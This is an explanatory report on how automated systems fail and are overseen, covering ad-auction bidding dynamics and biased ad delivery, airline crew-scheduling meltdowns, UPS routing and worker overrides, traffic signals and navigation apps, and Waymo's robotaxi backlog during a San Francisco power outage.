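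Bids in these models may never settle. Paes Leme and colleagues, who all worked at Google, assumed that each program has the exact value of every space, that the same spaces come up for sale repeatedly, and that each advertiser's target is fixed. Each program changes its multiplier at a rate equal to the value it receives minus what it pays. The bids of two programs then always settle, but those of three can cycle forever.

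Suppose there are three bidding programs, and A's bids set the price B pays, B's set the price C pays, and C's set the price A pays. When A raises its bids, B has to cut back. That lowers the price for C, which bids more, so A has to cut back. B then raises its bids, C cuts back, and A starts to raise its bids again. With only two programs, a rise in A's bids makes B cut back, which lowers the price A pays, so the bids settle, though the winner may depend on who started ahead.

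An advertiser who checks only monthly totals would miss such a cycle. Because the multiplier changes at a rate equal to the surplus of value over payment, the total surplus over a period T equals the multiplier's net change. If the multiplier always stays between 0 and some limit B, then:

Average surplus ≤ B / T

An average shortfall has the same limit, so over a long enough period the advertiser gets almost exactly the return it asked for, even if its bids rise and fall every day.

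Anagnostides and colleagues proved that automated bidding can be chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start grows until long-range prediction is practically impossible. Two bidding programs and two ad spaces are enough to produce chaos if the programs adjust in separate, fairly large steps. If they adjust continuously, the proof relies on a market specially designed to imitate a well-known chaotic electronic circuit.

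Both papers prove what could happen, without measuring a live market. In practice, people and ads come and go all day, which could break up a regular cycle or set off a new one. But the results are a reason not to rely on simulation alone to show that a new bidding program is safe. A cost cap has the advantage of working even if nobody can predict the bids.

### Skewed delivery that no advertiser chose

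An auction can also show men and women, or Black and white people, very different ads even when every advertiser asked to reach everyone. Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click for a job ad, and the best rival ad always scores 2 cents. The model predicts that 2.1% of men and 1.9% of women will click. The job ad therefore scores 2.1 cents with men and 1.9 cents with women, so it wins every auction for men and none for women. Real predictions and rivals vary from person to person, so the split is rarely this complete, but the auction can still turn a small difference in predictions into a large difference in audience.

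For their classic study, *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads that targeted the same audience and differed in one respect at a time. When only the budget changed, the same ad reached an audience that was more than 55% male on a very low budget and less than 45% male on a high one, probably because competition made women more expensive to reach.

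The picture mattered much more. An ad for bodybuilding went to an audience over 75% male on average, and one for cosmetics to an audience over 90% female. To find out whether users' clicks had caused this, Ali and colleagues made pictures 98% transparent, so people saw a white square but software could still read the image. In a test open to all US users, the audience was still about 60% male for the stereotypically male pictures and about 45% male for the stereotypically female ones. Since people could not see a difference, Facebook's software must have classified the pictures and predicted who would like them.

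The researchers then ran ads for eleven kinds of job, with five pictures for each. Facebook doesn't report race, so they used North Carolina voter records to select white and Black voters from different areas, then inferred race from where each ad appeared. Some ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi job ads was 75% Black. Audiences for housing ads ranged from about 51% to over 72% Black.

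All the job ads ran at the same time with the same target audience and budget, so competition from other advertisers cannot explain the differences in their delivery. The study could not establish how job ads in general are delivered, and Facebook has changed its system since. Its results did counter Facebook's claim that the US housing department, which was suing the company, had "no evidence" that ad delivery played a part in discrimination.

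### The Variance Reduction System

In June 2022, the US government and Meta settled a later lawsuit over housing ads. Meta paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054, according to the Department of Justice's summary of the case. It also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it.

Here "variance" means half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the ad's showings and its share of all ad showings to the eligible audience. If men and women each get half of all ad showings, but men get 40% of this ad's showings and women get 60%, the variance is (10% + 10%) / 2 = 10%. A tenth of the ad's showings would have to move from women to men to match the overall split.

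VRS measures this gap while the ad runs and raises or lowers the bid for particular viewers to shrink it. Meta trained the system by reinforcement learning on past data. It does not receive any individual's race or sex. To measure the gap by race, Meta estimates race from surnames and postal areas.

The settlement required the gap to be small for a set percentage of housing ads. The consultancy Guidehouse checks the results. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, and the Justice Department accepted the choice. The table gives the figures for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

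| Allowed gap | Ads with 300 or more showings: target | Achieved | Ads with more than 1,000 showings: target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and Guidehouse's calculation matched Meta's exactly. But Guidehouse used totals that Meta had supplied, so the match confirms the arithmetic, not the underlying counts. Guidehouse also tested Meta's sampling and its estimates of race with invented data, and judged that none of the problems it found changed the result. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the agreement required Meta to provide any information needed to verify that it met the targets, with court oversight through 27 June 2026.

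### Did it help?

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could meet these targets without giving more people a chance to see the ads. The targets count showings, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as balanced. They also give large and small campaigns equal weight. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for about 79% of all showings. A platform that corrected all but its largest housing ads could therefore meet a target of 81% while changing only a small part of what people see. The paper does not show that Meta did this.

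The researchers then tested VRS from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches VRS on. The ads were for things like golf, hair products and university courses, because an advertiser may not leave the label off a real housing ad. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

Without VRS, the gap by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. These results are encouraging, but the comparison is somewhat circular because the researchers could not see Meta's baseline and estimated it from the average delivery of the ads with VRS.

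The result for reach does not depend on that estimate. Ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. That ad tends to go to Black women anyway, so the six tests cannot show what happens to a housing ad that too few Black people see. Each version also ran with a different audience to keep the versions from competing with each other, so some of the difference may have come from other advertisers. Even so, the evidence suggests VRS made audiences more balanced partly by making them smaller.

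Meta has also voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, where the effect looked weaker. The hair-product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without VRS, 55–60% Black with a job or credit label, and 43–44% Black with the housing label. This evidence comes from one ad and three audiences, but it is a reason to ask Meta for targets for job and credit ads too.

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and running a separate campaign for each group. This generally reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost. Housing advertisers could not do this themselves because the settlement stops Meta from offering such targeting, but Meta could split budgets using the estimates it already makes.

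Meta presents VRS as a way to make access to opportunities fairer while respecting privacy. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), by a Meta vice-president and civil-rights lawyer, cites the outside reviewer's finding that the system met its targets. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes the aim as bringing the audience that sees an ad closer to the audience eligible for it. VRS seems to work by that standard, but it is less clear that it has helped many people find a home, which was not one of its targets. Upturn's *Evaluating Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025), an explainer from a civil-society group, calls the gaps in the scheme structural deficiencies.

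### What each party can see and stop

Advertisers can see their spending, their results and, on Facebook, the age, sex and location of the people reached. They cannot see individual bids, why they lost an auction or how VRS affected their costs. Their best independent evidence is their own sales, as in April 2023. They can pause a campaign within minutes or set a cost cap beforehand, although a cap that is too low may stop the ads from appearing. They have also lost some controls, such as the option to exclude particular apps from a campaign, which Meta removed in August 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements*).

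The platform can see nearly everything and is the only party that can stop the whole system. Stopping is fairly safe, unlike on a power grid, because an empty ad space costs money but endangers nobody. During the 2023 fault, Meta briefly stopped showing ads on part of its network. It could make such pauses automatic, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading after sharp price moves. For example, ads could pause when the average cost of a sale doubles within an hour across thousands of advertisers. The trigger would need sales data from outside the bidding system and some allowance for busy days such as Black Friday. But the platform earns money from many of the errors it would be stopping, which weakens its incentive to act.

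Outside auditors can buy ads and compare how the platform delivers them, and European transparency rules give them some more data. They can find a pattern that no single advertiser would notice, but they have no power to stop it. Guidehouse had an official role but ran no test ads and received no information about costs, so it could not have detected the price rise that Imana and colleagues found using 36 pairs of ads with a combined budget of $1,440.

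## Delivery routes and crew schedules: plans that must be repaired

A delivery round or crew schedule commits people for hours or days, whereas a new ad auction runs each time somebody opens a page. When part of the plan fails, staff have to repair the rest while vans and aircraft are already moving. Most programs that draw up these plans are conventional optimisation software.

### Choosing a route or a roster

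A routing program looks for the cheapest order in which a driver can visit a list of addresses and arrive within any promised times. Ten stops allow 3,628,800 orders. A typical driver for the US parcel company UPS makes 140 to 160 stops, and for 150 the number of orders has 263 digits. The problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in a practical time. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017) report in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* that an exact method would have taken UPS too long. The company knows a van's full list of parcels only when staff finish loading it, just before the driver leaves. If every driver had to wait one minute a day, it would cost UPS $15 million a year.

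UPS therefore settles for good routes that a computer can find quickly. Its program, ORION, uses local search, which starts with one route and keeps trying changes to it. Suppose four customers live 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilometres from the depot along one road, and the van visits them in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. Including the drive back, the route is 10 kilometres long. Swapping the second and third stops shortens it to 8, so the program keeps the change. Local search can get stuck on a route that no small change improves, even though a very different route would be shorter. ORION uses several techniques to avoid this, including one that sometimes accepts a worse route temporarily.

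An airline's crew program has to staff every flight at the lowest cost. It works with pairings, which are sequences of flights that start and end at a crew's home base. With m possible pairings, it minimises this sum:

Total cost = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₘxₘ

Here c is the cost of a pairing, and x is 1 if the program chooses that pairing and 0 if it doesn't. The chosen pairings must include every flight exactly once and obey the legal limits on working hours and rest. If a crew could take any of five flights after each landing, there would be almost 49 million possible twelve-flight pairings starting from a given flight. No airline can compare every combination of pairings, so the program concentrates on the promising ones.

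### What one late crew can do

Suppose a flight is due in Chicago at noon. At 12:45, its pilots are scheduled to fly another aircraft to Dallas, its flight attendants are scheduled to work a flight to Phoenix, and the aircraft is scheduled to leave for Boston with a fresh crew. Each change takes half an hour, which leaves 15 minutes to spare. If the flight lands at 2 pm, none of the three departures can leave before 2:30.

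The delay also affects people who were on time. The attendants for the Dallas flight have been waiting at the gate, and the wait counts toward their working hours. If one of them can no longer finish the flight within the legal limit, the airline has to find a replacement or cancel the flight, even though the pilots have arrived.

More slack would help, but the airline pays for it every day. Let c be the cost of one more minute of planned waiting and k the cost of a minute's delay. The extra minute saves money only when the crew is later than the existing slack allows, so it is worth adding as long as:

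Chance that the crew is later than the planned slack > c / k

If c is $10 and k is $100, the airline should add slack until crews overrun it only one time in ten. If each late crew delays three flights, k rises to $300 and the target falls to one time in thirty. An airline that counted only one of those flights would plan too little slack.

The formula also treats each late crew as a separate event. In a storm, hundreds of crews are late together and use up the reserves, so each further delay costs far more than it would on an ordinary day. But adding 15 minutes to 3,000 connections would cost this airline $450,000 a day. Most of the benefit would come in a few bad weeks, so a manager might cut the slack after a good year.

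When the plan breaks, the airline can swap crews or aircraft, call in reserves, fly empty aircraft to where it needs them, or send crews as passengers (deadheading). *Airline recovery problem under disruptions* (2024) reviews methods for choosing among these repairs. In the Chicago example, pilots who landed on time and were waiting for a 3 pm flight could take the Dallas flight, and the late pilots could take the 3 pm flight. A tight plan is also harder to repair, because a swap needs a crew with time to spare. If every crew in Chicago has a 45-minute connection, there is nobody to swap with.

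The repair has several parts that affect one another. *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (2025) explains that planners can divide the work into aircraft, crew and passengers and solve each part in turn. But if they solve the aircraft part by putting a different type of aircraft on a flight, they then have to find a crew qualified to fly it, and there may not be one.

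### Southwest in December 2022

Southwest Airlines had this problem during Winter Storm Elliott. From the evening of 21 December 2022, it cancelled almost every flight at Denver, its largest station, for about a day and a half, and Chicago Midway followed the next day. In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Southwest's chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson (2023), told a US Senate committee that a quarter of the airline's flight crews were based at the two airports. Crews usually worked three-day pairings, so a crew stuck in Denver on the first day left flights uncovered elsewhere on the second and third.

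Southwest normally cancels flights in batches well before a storm. This time, communication between its control centres and crew schedulers deteriorated, and staff cancelled many flights shortly before departure. Each late cancellation changed the schedules of more crews. Watterson said the crew software never stopped working, but schedulers could not record the changes fast enough. Without up-to-date records of where crews were, the software could not reassign them. It also had no function for repairing a large backlog of broken pairings.

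In an invented example, schedulers can handle 100 changes an hour and a storm produces 150, so after ten hours 500 changes are waiting. If new changes then fall to 90 an hour, clearing the backlog takes another 50 hours. If the airline cancels enough flights to cut new changes to 20 an hour, it takes just over six hours. A real backlog can be worse, because a new crew for a 6 pm flight is no use if it is found at 7 pm. In congestive collapse, so much work expires that the system makes no progress. Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, said the software was having to solve problems "that were already in the past".

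Casey Murray (2023), president of the pilots' union, told the same hearing that Southwest used two programs that did not work together. One, which staff called the Baker, rearranged aircraft and passengers without properly accounting for crews. The other, SkySolver, reassigned the crews and could conflict with the Baker's plan. Other airlines used SkySolver in the same storm without trouble, which suggests the fault lay mainly in how Southwest had combined its systems.

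Schedulers tracked crews by hand and matched them to aircraft with pencil and paper. Crews spent hours on hold trying to tell the company where they were. The airline flew 517 empty aircraft to reposition them, some on routes where it had just cancelled passenger flights. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day were travelling as passengers, and nearly all the cancelled flights had an assigned captain and first officer. The union had reasons to blame management, since it bargains with Southwest over pay and conditions, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a simple shortage of pilots.

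According to Murray, some staffing decisions made matters worse. Southwest used its reserve pilots before offering overtime to volunteers, which saved money at first but left fewer reserves for later. It also had no extra schedulers on standby. The union had warned about the scheduling system since 2014, and thunderstorms in Florida had caused a similar failure in October 2021, with more than 2,200 cancellations.

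Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, looked for another cause in public flight data. Using a machine-learned model, they inferred that Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix were running short of aircraft over the first four days. Las Vegas and Phoenix had no severe weather, but nearly half of the aircraft bound for them passed through Denver or Chicago Midway. They suggest monitoring such shortages as an early warning. Their evidence is thin, since the model had only a few disrupted days to learn from. It also had no separate variable for crews, so it may not have distinguished an aircraft stuck at Denver for lack of pilots from one stuck there by snow.

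On 26 December, Southwest decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. Staff used the time to move crews and aircraft into position, and the airline returned to a nearly full schedule on 30 December. Watterson called the tactic successful. Murray objected that managers had cut flights without checking which ones had crews, and so had broken more connections. Both could be right, because a smaller schedule gives staff time to catch up even if managers cancel the wrong flights.

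Southwest Airlines cancelled 16,900 flights during the 2022 holiday period, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). The department penalized the airline for its treatment of customers, including slow refunds, poor notice of cancellations and an overwhelmed call centre. It also investigated whether Southwest's schedule was unrealistic, but closed that inquiry without a finding. Southwest disputed many of the department's findings (Fortune, 2023).

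Only $35 million of the $140 million was payable to the US Treasury. Most of the rest was credit for vouchers and loyalty points. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) waived the final $11 million in December 2025 because Southwest had spent $112.4 million on its operations control centre, partly on programs that help aircraft and crews recover from disruption. Among the ten largest US airlines, Southwest had risen from sixth to third for punctuality and from eighth to third for completing its flights. Daily service had improved, but these rankings cannot show how the new programs would handle another mass cancellation.

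### Delta in July 2024

Delta Air Lines' crews were in roughly the right places on the morning of 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Delta's technicians had to repair and restart each affected system by hand. They had most applications running in time for a first departure from Atlanta at about 7:30 that morning, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC's *Why Delta was hit so hard by the global IT outage* (2024).

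Delta's crew-tracking program was still out of date after it was restarted. While it was down, flights had changed and crews had missed their connections, and its queue held more than 2,000 items that needed fixing. Delta's technology chief told staff that "we have a catch-up to do", KQED reported. His team built extra copies of the system to get through the queue faster. Meanwhile, one or two members of a crew would reach a gate and wait for the others until their legal working hours ran out, so Delta could not use them for the rest of that day either.

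By 23 July, Delta said it had cut the backlog by 75% in 36 hours, and 1,500 employees had volunteered to help at airports and elsewhere. It still cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, while United Airlines cancelled about 1,500 after the same faulty update, according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). This suggests that slow recovery, rather than the crash itself, caused most of Delta's cancellations, though the comparison is inexact because the airlines differed in how much they relied on Windows.

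Delta said its crews were fully staffed, so a shortage of people probably did not cause the delay. But this is the company's own account, and Delta and CrowdStrike have sued each other over who was to blame. The Department of Transportation opened an inquiry in July 2024 and closed it in November 2025 without a penalty. It found that passengers had received prompt refunds and adequate help, but its published reasons do not explain why the crew system recovered so slowly.

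### IndiGo in December 2025

The Indian airline IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852 from 3 to 5 December 2025, stranding more than 300,000 passengers, according to the state broadcaster News On AIR (2026). Months of planning decisions led to the failure. India had revised its limits on flight crews' working hours, and IndiGo did not implement the new rules properly.

The Wire reported that a four-member committee appointed by the regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation, blamed "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for the rules, and weaknesses in software support and management oversight. The airline had also kept too little spare capacity. Suppose a roster uses 95 of every 100 shifts that crews can legally work. New rules that remove 10 shifts leave the airline five short, even if nobody is ill and the weather is fine. A scheduling program cannot fix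 the shortage by rearranging shifts, because no legal arrangement covers every flight. An airline that had used only 85 shifts would still have five to spare.

The regulator fined the airline 222 million rupees. IndiGo (2026) said in its stock-exchange filing that 18 million was for breaches of the rules and 204 million for 68 days of continued non-compliance. The airline also had to provide a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which the regulator would release in stages as it verified reforms. Three managers, including one responsible for crew resources, received warnings for lapses in staff planning and rostering, according to The Pioneer's *IndiGo fined INR 22.2 cr for December chaos*.

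An aviation consultant quoted in Outlook Business put the fine at about $2.2 million and thought IndiGo had got off lightly. The fine works out to less than $900 per cancelled flight. Delta estimated its 2024 loss at about $500 million, or $71,000 per cancelled flight, without any fine. Airlines therefore already have a strong financial reason to avoid these failures. The guarantee may have more effect than the fine because IndiGo gets the money back only if it changes how it plans.

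The three cases call for different remedies. Delta needed a crew tracker that could handle a surge of changes after a restart. Better software would have helped Southwest too, along with earlier cancellations and more careful use of reserves. IndiGo needed more crews or fewer flights before the new rules took effect, because neither faster software nor more effort from control room staff could have increased the hours its crews could legally work.

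### What UPS learned from its drivers

Human judgement can also improve a plan before anything goes wrong. When UPS tested the first version of ORION on real rounds, the routes looked cheaper on a computer but were almost unusable. The routes changed too much from day to day and ignored the order in which staff had loaded the parcels, so drivers had to search the van at each stop. The program scheduled deliveries to some businesses near the end of the day, when drivers normally collected parcels there. The maps also put some customers in the wrong place. UPS stopped the tests and gave the team a year to prove the idea or give it up.

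Holland and colleagues, who all worked for UPS, describe how the team then built some of the drivers' habits into the program. UPS already had a standard path through each area, which drivers adjusted using their own judgement. From past deliveries, the team worked out how early or late each customer usually came on the route. If a customer had been anywhere from third to tenth, ORION could still make it the fifteenth stop, but this added a penalty to the route's score. Planners could tighten these limits before Christmas, when vans are so full that the loading order matters more. Other penalties discouraged left turns and zigzagging across busy streets.

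With these changes, ORION's adjustments to the standard path were better on average than the drivers' own. In one example, a driver visited each of two neighbourhoods twice, while ORION's route visited each once and was 30 miles shorter. Drivers knew things that the first program didn't, but few people could compare thousands of possible detours each morning.

The evidence comes from UPS's own tests. In 2008 the team optimised every route at a centre with about 20 drivers in York, Pennsylvania, so that it would not count work shifted between drivers as a saving. The overall result improved only after the team corrected the maps and other data and trained the staff, so some of the gain may have come from better data rather than better routes. UPS later expected ORION to save $300 million to $400 million a year across 55,000 drivers.

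Before following ORION's routes, every driver had to take two simulated rides in their own van. According to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, UPS still encouraged drivers to use their judgement, because one algorithm covered very different kinds of territory. UPS also valued one mile saved per driver per day at $50 million a year, so the expected savings would correspond to six to eight miles a day for each driver if they all came from shorter routes. A driver who regularly adds a few miles out of habit can cancel much of that gain, but a driver who knows that a bridge is closed may save more than ORION could.

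### Testing overrides in warehouses and shops

A company cannot tell from an average comparison which overrides to allow. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied this question in Alibaba's warehouses in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*. Software at the Chinese company generated instructions for which box to use for an order and how to pack it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, and these departures increased packing time overall.

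The researchers identified two reasons for departing from the instructions. Sometimes the worker had information that the software lacked and found a better solution. A worker might see, for example, that a soft toy would squash into a smaller space. In other cases, the instructions were too hard to carry out exactly, or the worker did not want to try. A tight arrangement that fits on a computer can take several attempts with real objects, and fetching a larger box may be quicker.

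Sun and colleagues then used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to larger boxes, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new program. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

The fall in packing time is stronger evidence than the fall in overrides. If the new program specifies a larger box to begin with, workers have less reason to switch to one, so overrides can fall without any improvement. As with skip rates on the British grid, fewer overrides are useful only if the decisions are better. Packing time also doesn't account for the extra cardboard and van space that larger boxes need.

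An online shop can test staff overrides even more directly, by blocking some price changes and comparing the results with those it allows. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this in a field experiment covering 32,000 products in 12 countries. An algorithm predicted which of the prices proposed by staff would do worst, and the company blocked some of these changes and let others through. On average, it did better when it blocked them. The experiment covered only overrides that already looked poor, to limit the business risk, so its result does not mean that staff should never change a price.

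Blocking some overrides can be better than allowing or banning them all. Suppose staff make 1,000 overrides, of which 700 gain £10 each and 300 lose £40 each. Together they lose £5,000. A ban would save that £5,000, but it would also forgo the £7,000 gained from the good overrides. A filter that blocked 200 of the bad overrides and 50 of the good ones would save £7,500, leaving a net gain of £2,500. The filter can make mistakes and still be useful, but it needs records of past overrides and their results.

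*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which summarises research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved on the forecasts when there was little past data or conditions were very uncertain. A manager might know, for example, that a festival is coming to town. Managers made the forecasts worse when they were under pressure from other people in the business or had the wrong incentives. A manager might raise a sales forecast, for instance, because a supplier wants a bigger order. The summary gives no figures, but the distinction seems sensible, and a company could apply it by asking staff to record a reason for each override.

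These studies cover routine decisions, but a crew scheduler in a storm makes hundreds of connected decisions with out-of-date information and may not see another such storm for years. Southwest's software produced no good plan for its schedulers to override. The pilots' union asked for full-scale simulations, which could provide some of the missing evidence. An airline could replay the records of a past storm, have one team follow the program's repairs and another change them, and count how many flights each team saved.

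## Road traffic: signals, route advice and robotaxi fleets

Nobody employs all the drivers on a public road, so nobody can reassign them the way an airline reassigns its crews when a plan fails. A city's control room controls the traffic signals, navigation apps advise drivers on routes, and robotaxi companies direct their own cars. These systems have different owners and aims, and each affects the traffic that the others have to handle.

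### How signals set their timings

Sensors in or above the road count the cars approaching a junction. From these counts, software sets the length of a full cycle of the lights, the green time for each direction, and the delay between one junction's green light and the next one's. Most of this software is conventional. A formula that the British engineer F. V. Webster published in 1958 shows the logic:

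Cycle length in seconds = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

L is the time lost in each cycle while traffic stops and starts. Y is the share of the junction's capacity that the traffic needs, added up over the directions that take turns. Suppose the main road needs 35%, the cross street needs 25%, and each cycle loses 10 seconds. The best cycle is then 50 seconds, with about 23 seconds of green for the main road and 17 for the cross street. If a football match ends and Y rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the best cycle doubles to 100 seconds. When Y reaches 1, the formula gives no cycle length, because cars are arriving at least as fast as the junction can pass them.

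An adaptive system revises its timings as the counts change. SCOOT, which British researchers developed in the 1970s, adjusts them by a few seconds at a time. These small steps make it less likely to overshoot the way the ad-pacing software did when its reports came late. SCOOT also coordinates neighbouring junctions. If two are 400 metres apart and traffic moves at 50 kilometres an hour, the second light should turn green about 29 seconds after the first.

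Control-room staff can replace the calculated timings with a stored plan, or hold a light green for a fire engine. A police officer at the junction can often open a panel in the roadside cabinet and change the lights by hand. The officer can see things the sensors miss, such as a lorry stuck across two lanes, but may not see the next junction. A lane of waiting cars moves off at about one car every two seconds, so an extra 30 seconds of green releases about 15 cars. If the next block has room for only ten, the other five stop in the junction and obstruct the cross street.

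A traffic signal controller that loses contact with the central computer can run timings stored in its own cabinet. If a fault would give a green light to two conflicting streams of traffic, a separate device in the cabinet overrides the controller and, in the United States, typically sets the lights flashing red. Both fallbacks are simple and work without a message from the control room. In a power cut, the lights go dark unless the junction has a battery. Drivers in California must treat a dark junction as an all-way stop.

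### How route advice changes the traffic it predicts

Traffic signals respond to drivers who have already chosen a route, while a navigation app influences the choice. If enough drivers follow its advice, they change the journey times the advice was based on.

Suppose 2,000 cars an hour travel between two suburbs, by a main road or a side street. The journey times are:

Main road, in minutes = 10 + cars per hour / 100

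Side street, in minutes = 15 + cars per hour / 50

At first everyone takes the main road, which takes 30 minutes, while the empty side street would take 15. Half the drivers use the same app, and it sends all 1,000 of them down the side street. Their journey now takes 35 minutes, and the main road takes 20. When the app receives these times, it sends its users back to the main road, which then takes 30 minutes again. Each time, the app follows the latest report and its users end up on the slower road.

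The app could do better by sending only 500 drivers down the side street. Both routes would then take 25 minutes, and everyone would save five minutes, including drivers who have never installed the app. But the company would have to predict how many drivers will follow its advice and how they will affect traffic. It would also need to know what its competitors are doing. If two companies each calculated that 500 cars should leave the main road, and each sent 500 of its own users, the side street would again have 1,000 cars and take 35 minutes.

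Residents of the side street are worse off even with the better split, because a car now passes about every seven seconds. Suppose the city installs speed humps that add three minutes to a trip along the side street. Drivers settle into a new balance, with 400 cars an hour on the side street and a trip of 26 minutes on either route. The humps have cut the through traffic by a fifth and added a minute to each of the 2,000 drivers' trips.

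Late or incomplete information can be dangerous in an evacuation. When the Skirball fire burned beside a Los Angeles motorway in December 2017, the city's police asked drivers not to rely on navigation apps, which were directing people into threatened neighbourhoods. The streets there looked fast because evacuation orders had emptied them. As with the false zeros in Australia's solar forecasts, the software accepted a plausible reading that had an unusual cause.

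### A new road that slows everyone down

In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every journey longer, even if the number of drivers stays the same. Suppose 3,000 cars travel from a suburb to a city centre each morning. They can take a northern route, with a narrow road and then a wide one, or a southern route, with a wide road and then a narrow one. Each wide road always takes 35 minutes. Each narrow road takes one minute for every 100 cars using it. With 1,500 cars on each route, every journey takes 15 + 35 = 50 minutes.

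The city then opens a two-minute link from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second. The first driver to use it gets to work in about 15 + 2 + 15 = 32 minutes, so others follow. Each driver on the link adds traffic to both narrow roads. Once all 3,000 drivers use it, the journey takes 30 + 2 + 30 = 62 minutes. Either old route would now take 65 minutes, so no driver has a reason to switch back.

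The table shows what happens as more drivers learn about the link, if the rest divide equally between the old routes.

| Drivers using the link | Their journey | Everyone else's journey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 500 | 37 minutes | 52.5 minutes | 49.9 minutes |
| 1,500 | 47 minutes | 57.5 minutes | 52.3 minutes |
| 3,000 | 62 minutes | – | 62 minutes |

A shortcut that only 500 local drivers know does almost no harm on average. A navigation app can tell the other 2,500 drivers about it within weeks. No single driver's journey would reveal the resulting harm, because the shortcut is the fastest route available at every stage.

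The computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that if the delay on each road grows linearly with its traffic, drivers who choose their own routes spend at most a third more time in total than they would under the best possible routing. In the example they spend about 24% more. Real queues grow much faster than linearly as a road nears its capacity, so the extra time can be larger in a congested city.

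### Correcting the advice

The city could restore the 50-minute journey by closing the link. A toll could have the same effect, but it would have to be worth more than 18 minutes of a driver's time, since the first driver to take the link saves that much. An app could also help by showing the link to only a few hundred users, but those users would arrive 15 minutes before everyone else. Other drivers who discovered this would have good reason to switch apps. Spreading drivers is much easier when the routes take equally long, as in the side-street example.

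Cities can also change the information the app receives. Public agencies can report road closures to Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, through its data-sharing programme. This is quick and cheap, but the company decides how its software uses the reports. A physical barrier or a turn ban applies to every driver, whichever app they use, though it also inconveniences residents.

In January 2018, Leonia, a New Jersey borough near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 streets to non-residents during rush hours so that apps would stop offering them as shortcuts. A judge struck the rule down later that year. Neither Leonia's dispute nor the Los Angeles fire produced a measure of how many drivers had come because of an app. Traffic counts alone can't be used to work this out, because a jam on the main road would push some drivers into side streets anyway. The app companies could work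 it out from their trip records.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A robotaxi company has far more control over its cars than a navigation app has over drivers, but its cars can still obstruct one another. The American company Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's driving software relies heavily on machine learning, but the weak point that evening was that cars had to wait in a queue for human help.

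Waymo's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes request a "confirmation check" from remote assistance, staff who answer the cars' questions remotely. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

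Some signals had failed by noon, but the fleet managed without notable trouble for several hours before the backlog began. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise well above their usual level. Residents filmed cars stopped at junctions, some in the middle, with their hazard lights flashing. One man told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his flat and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them.

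The city had trouble reaching Waymo. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on the company's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline in all. The surge in requests for remote assistance had delayed answers there too, so the event that stranded the cars also slowed efforts to report them.

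Waymo suspended its service that evening, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It described the pause as a response to the worsening outage and the city's request that people stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie, quoted by Axios, said he heard that Waymos were blocking emergency vehicles, called the chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road immediately, and that the company complied. The two accounts are compatible, but getting a fleet off the road shouldn't depend on a mayor being able to phone the company's chief executive.

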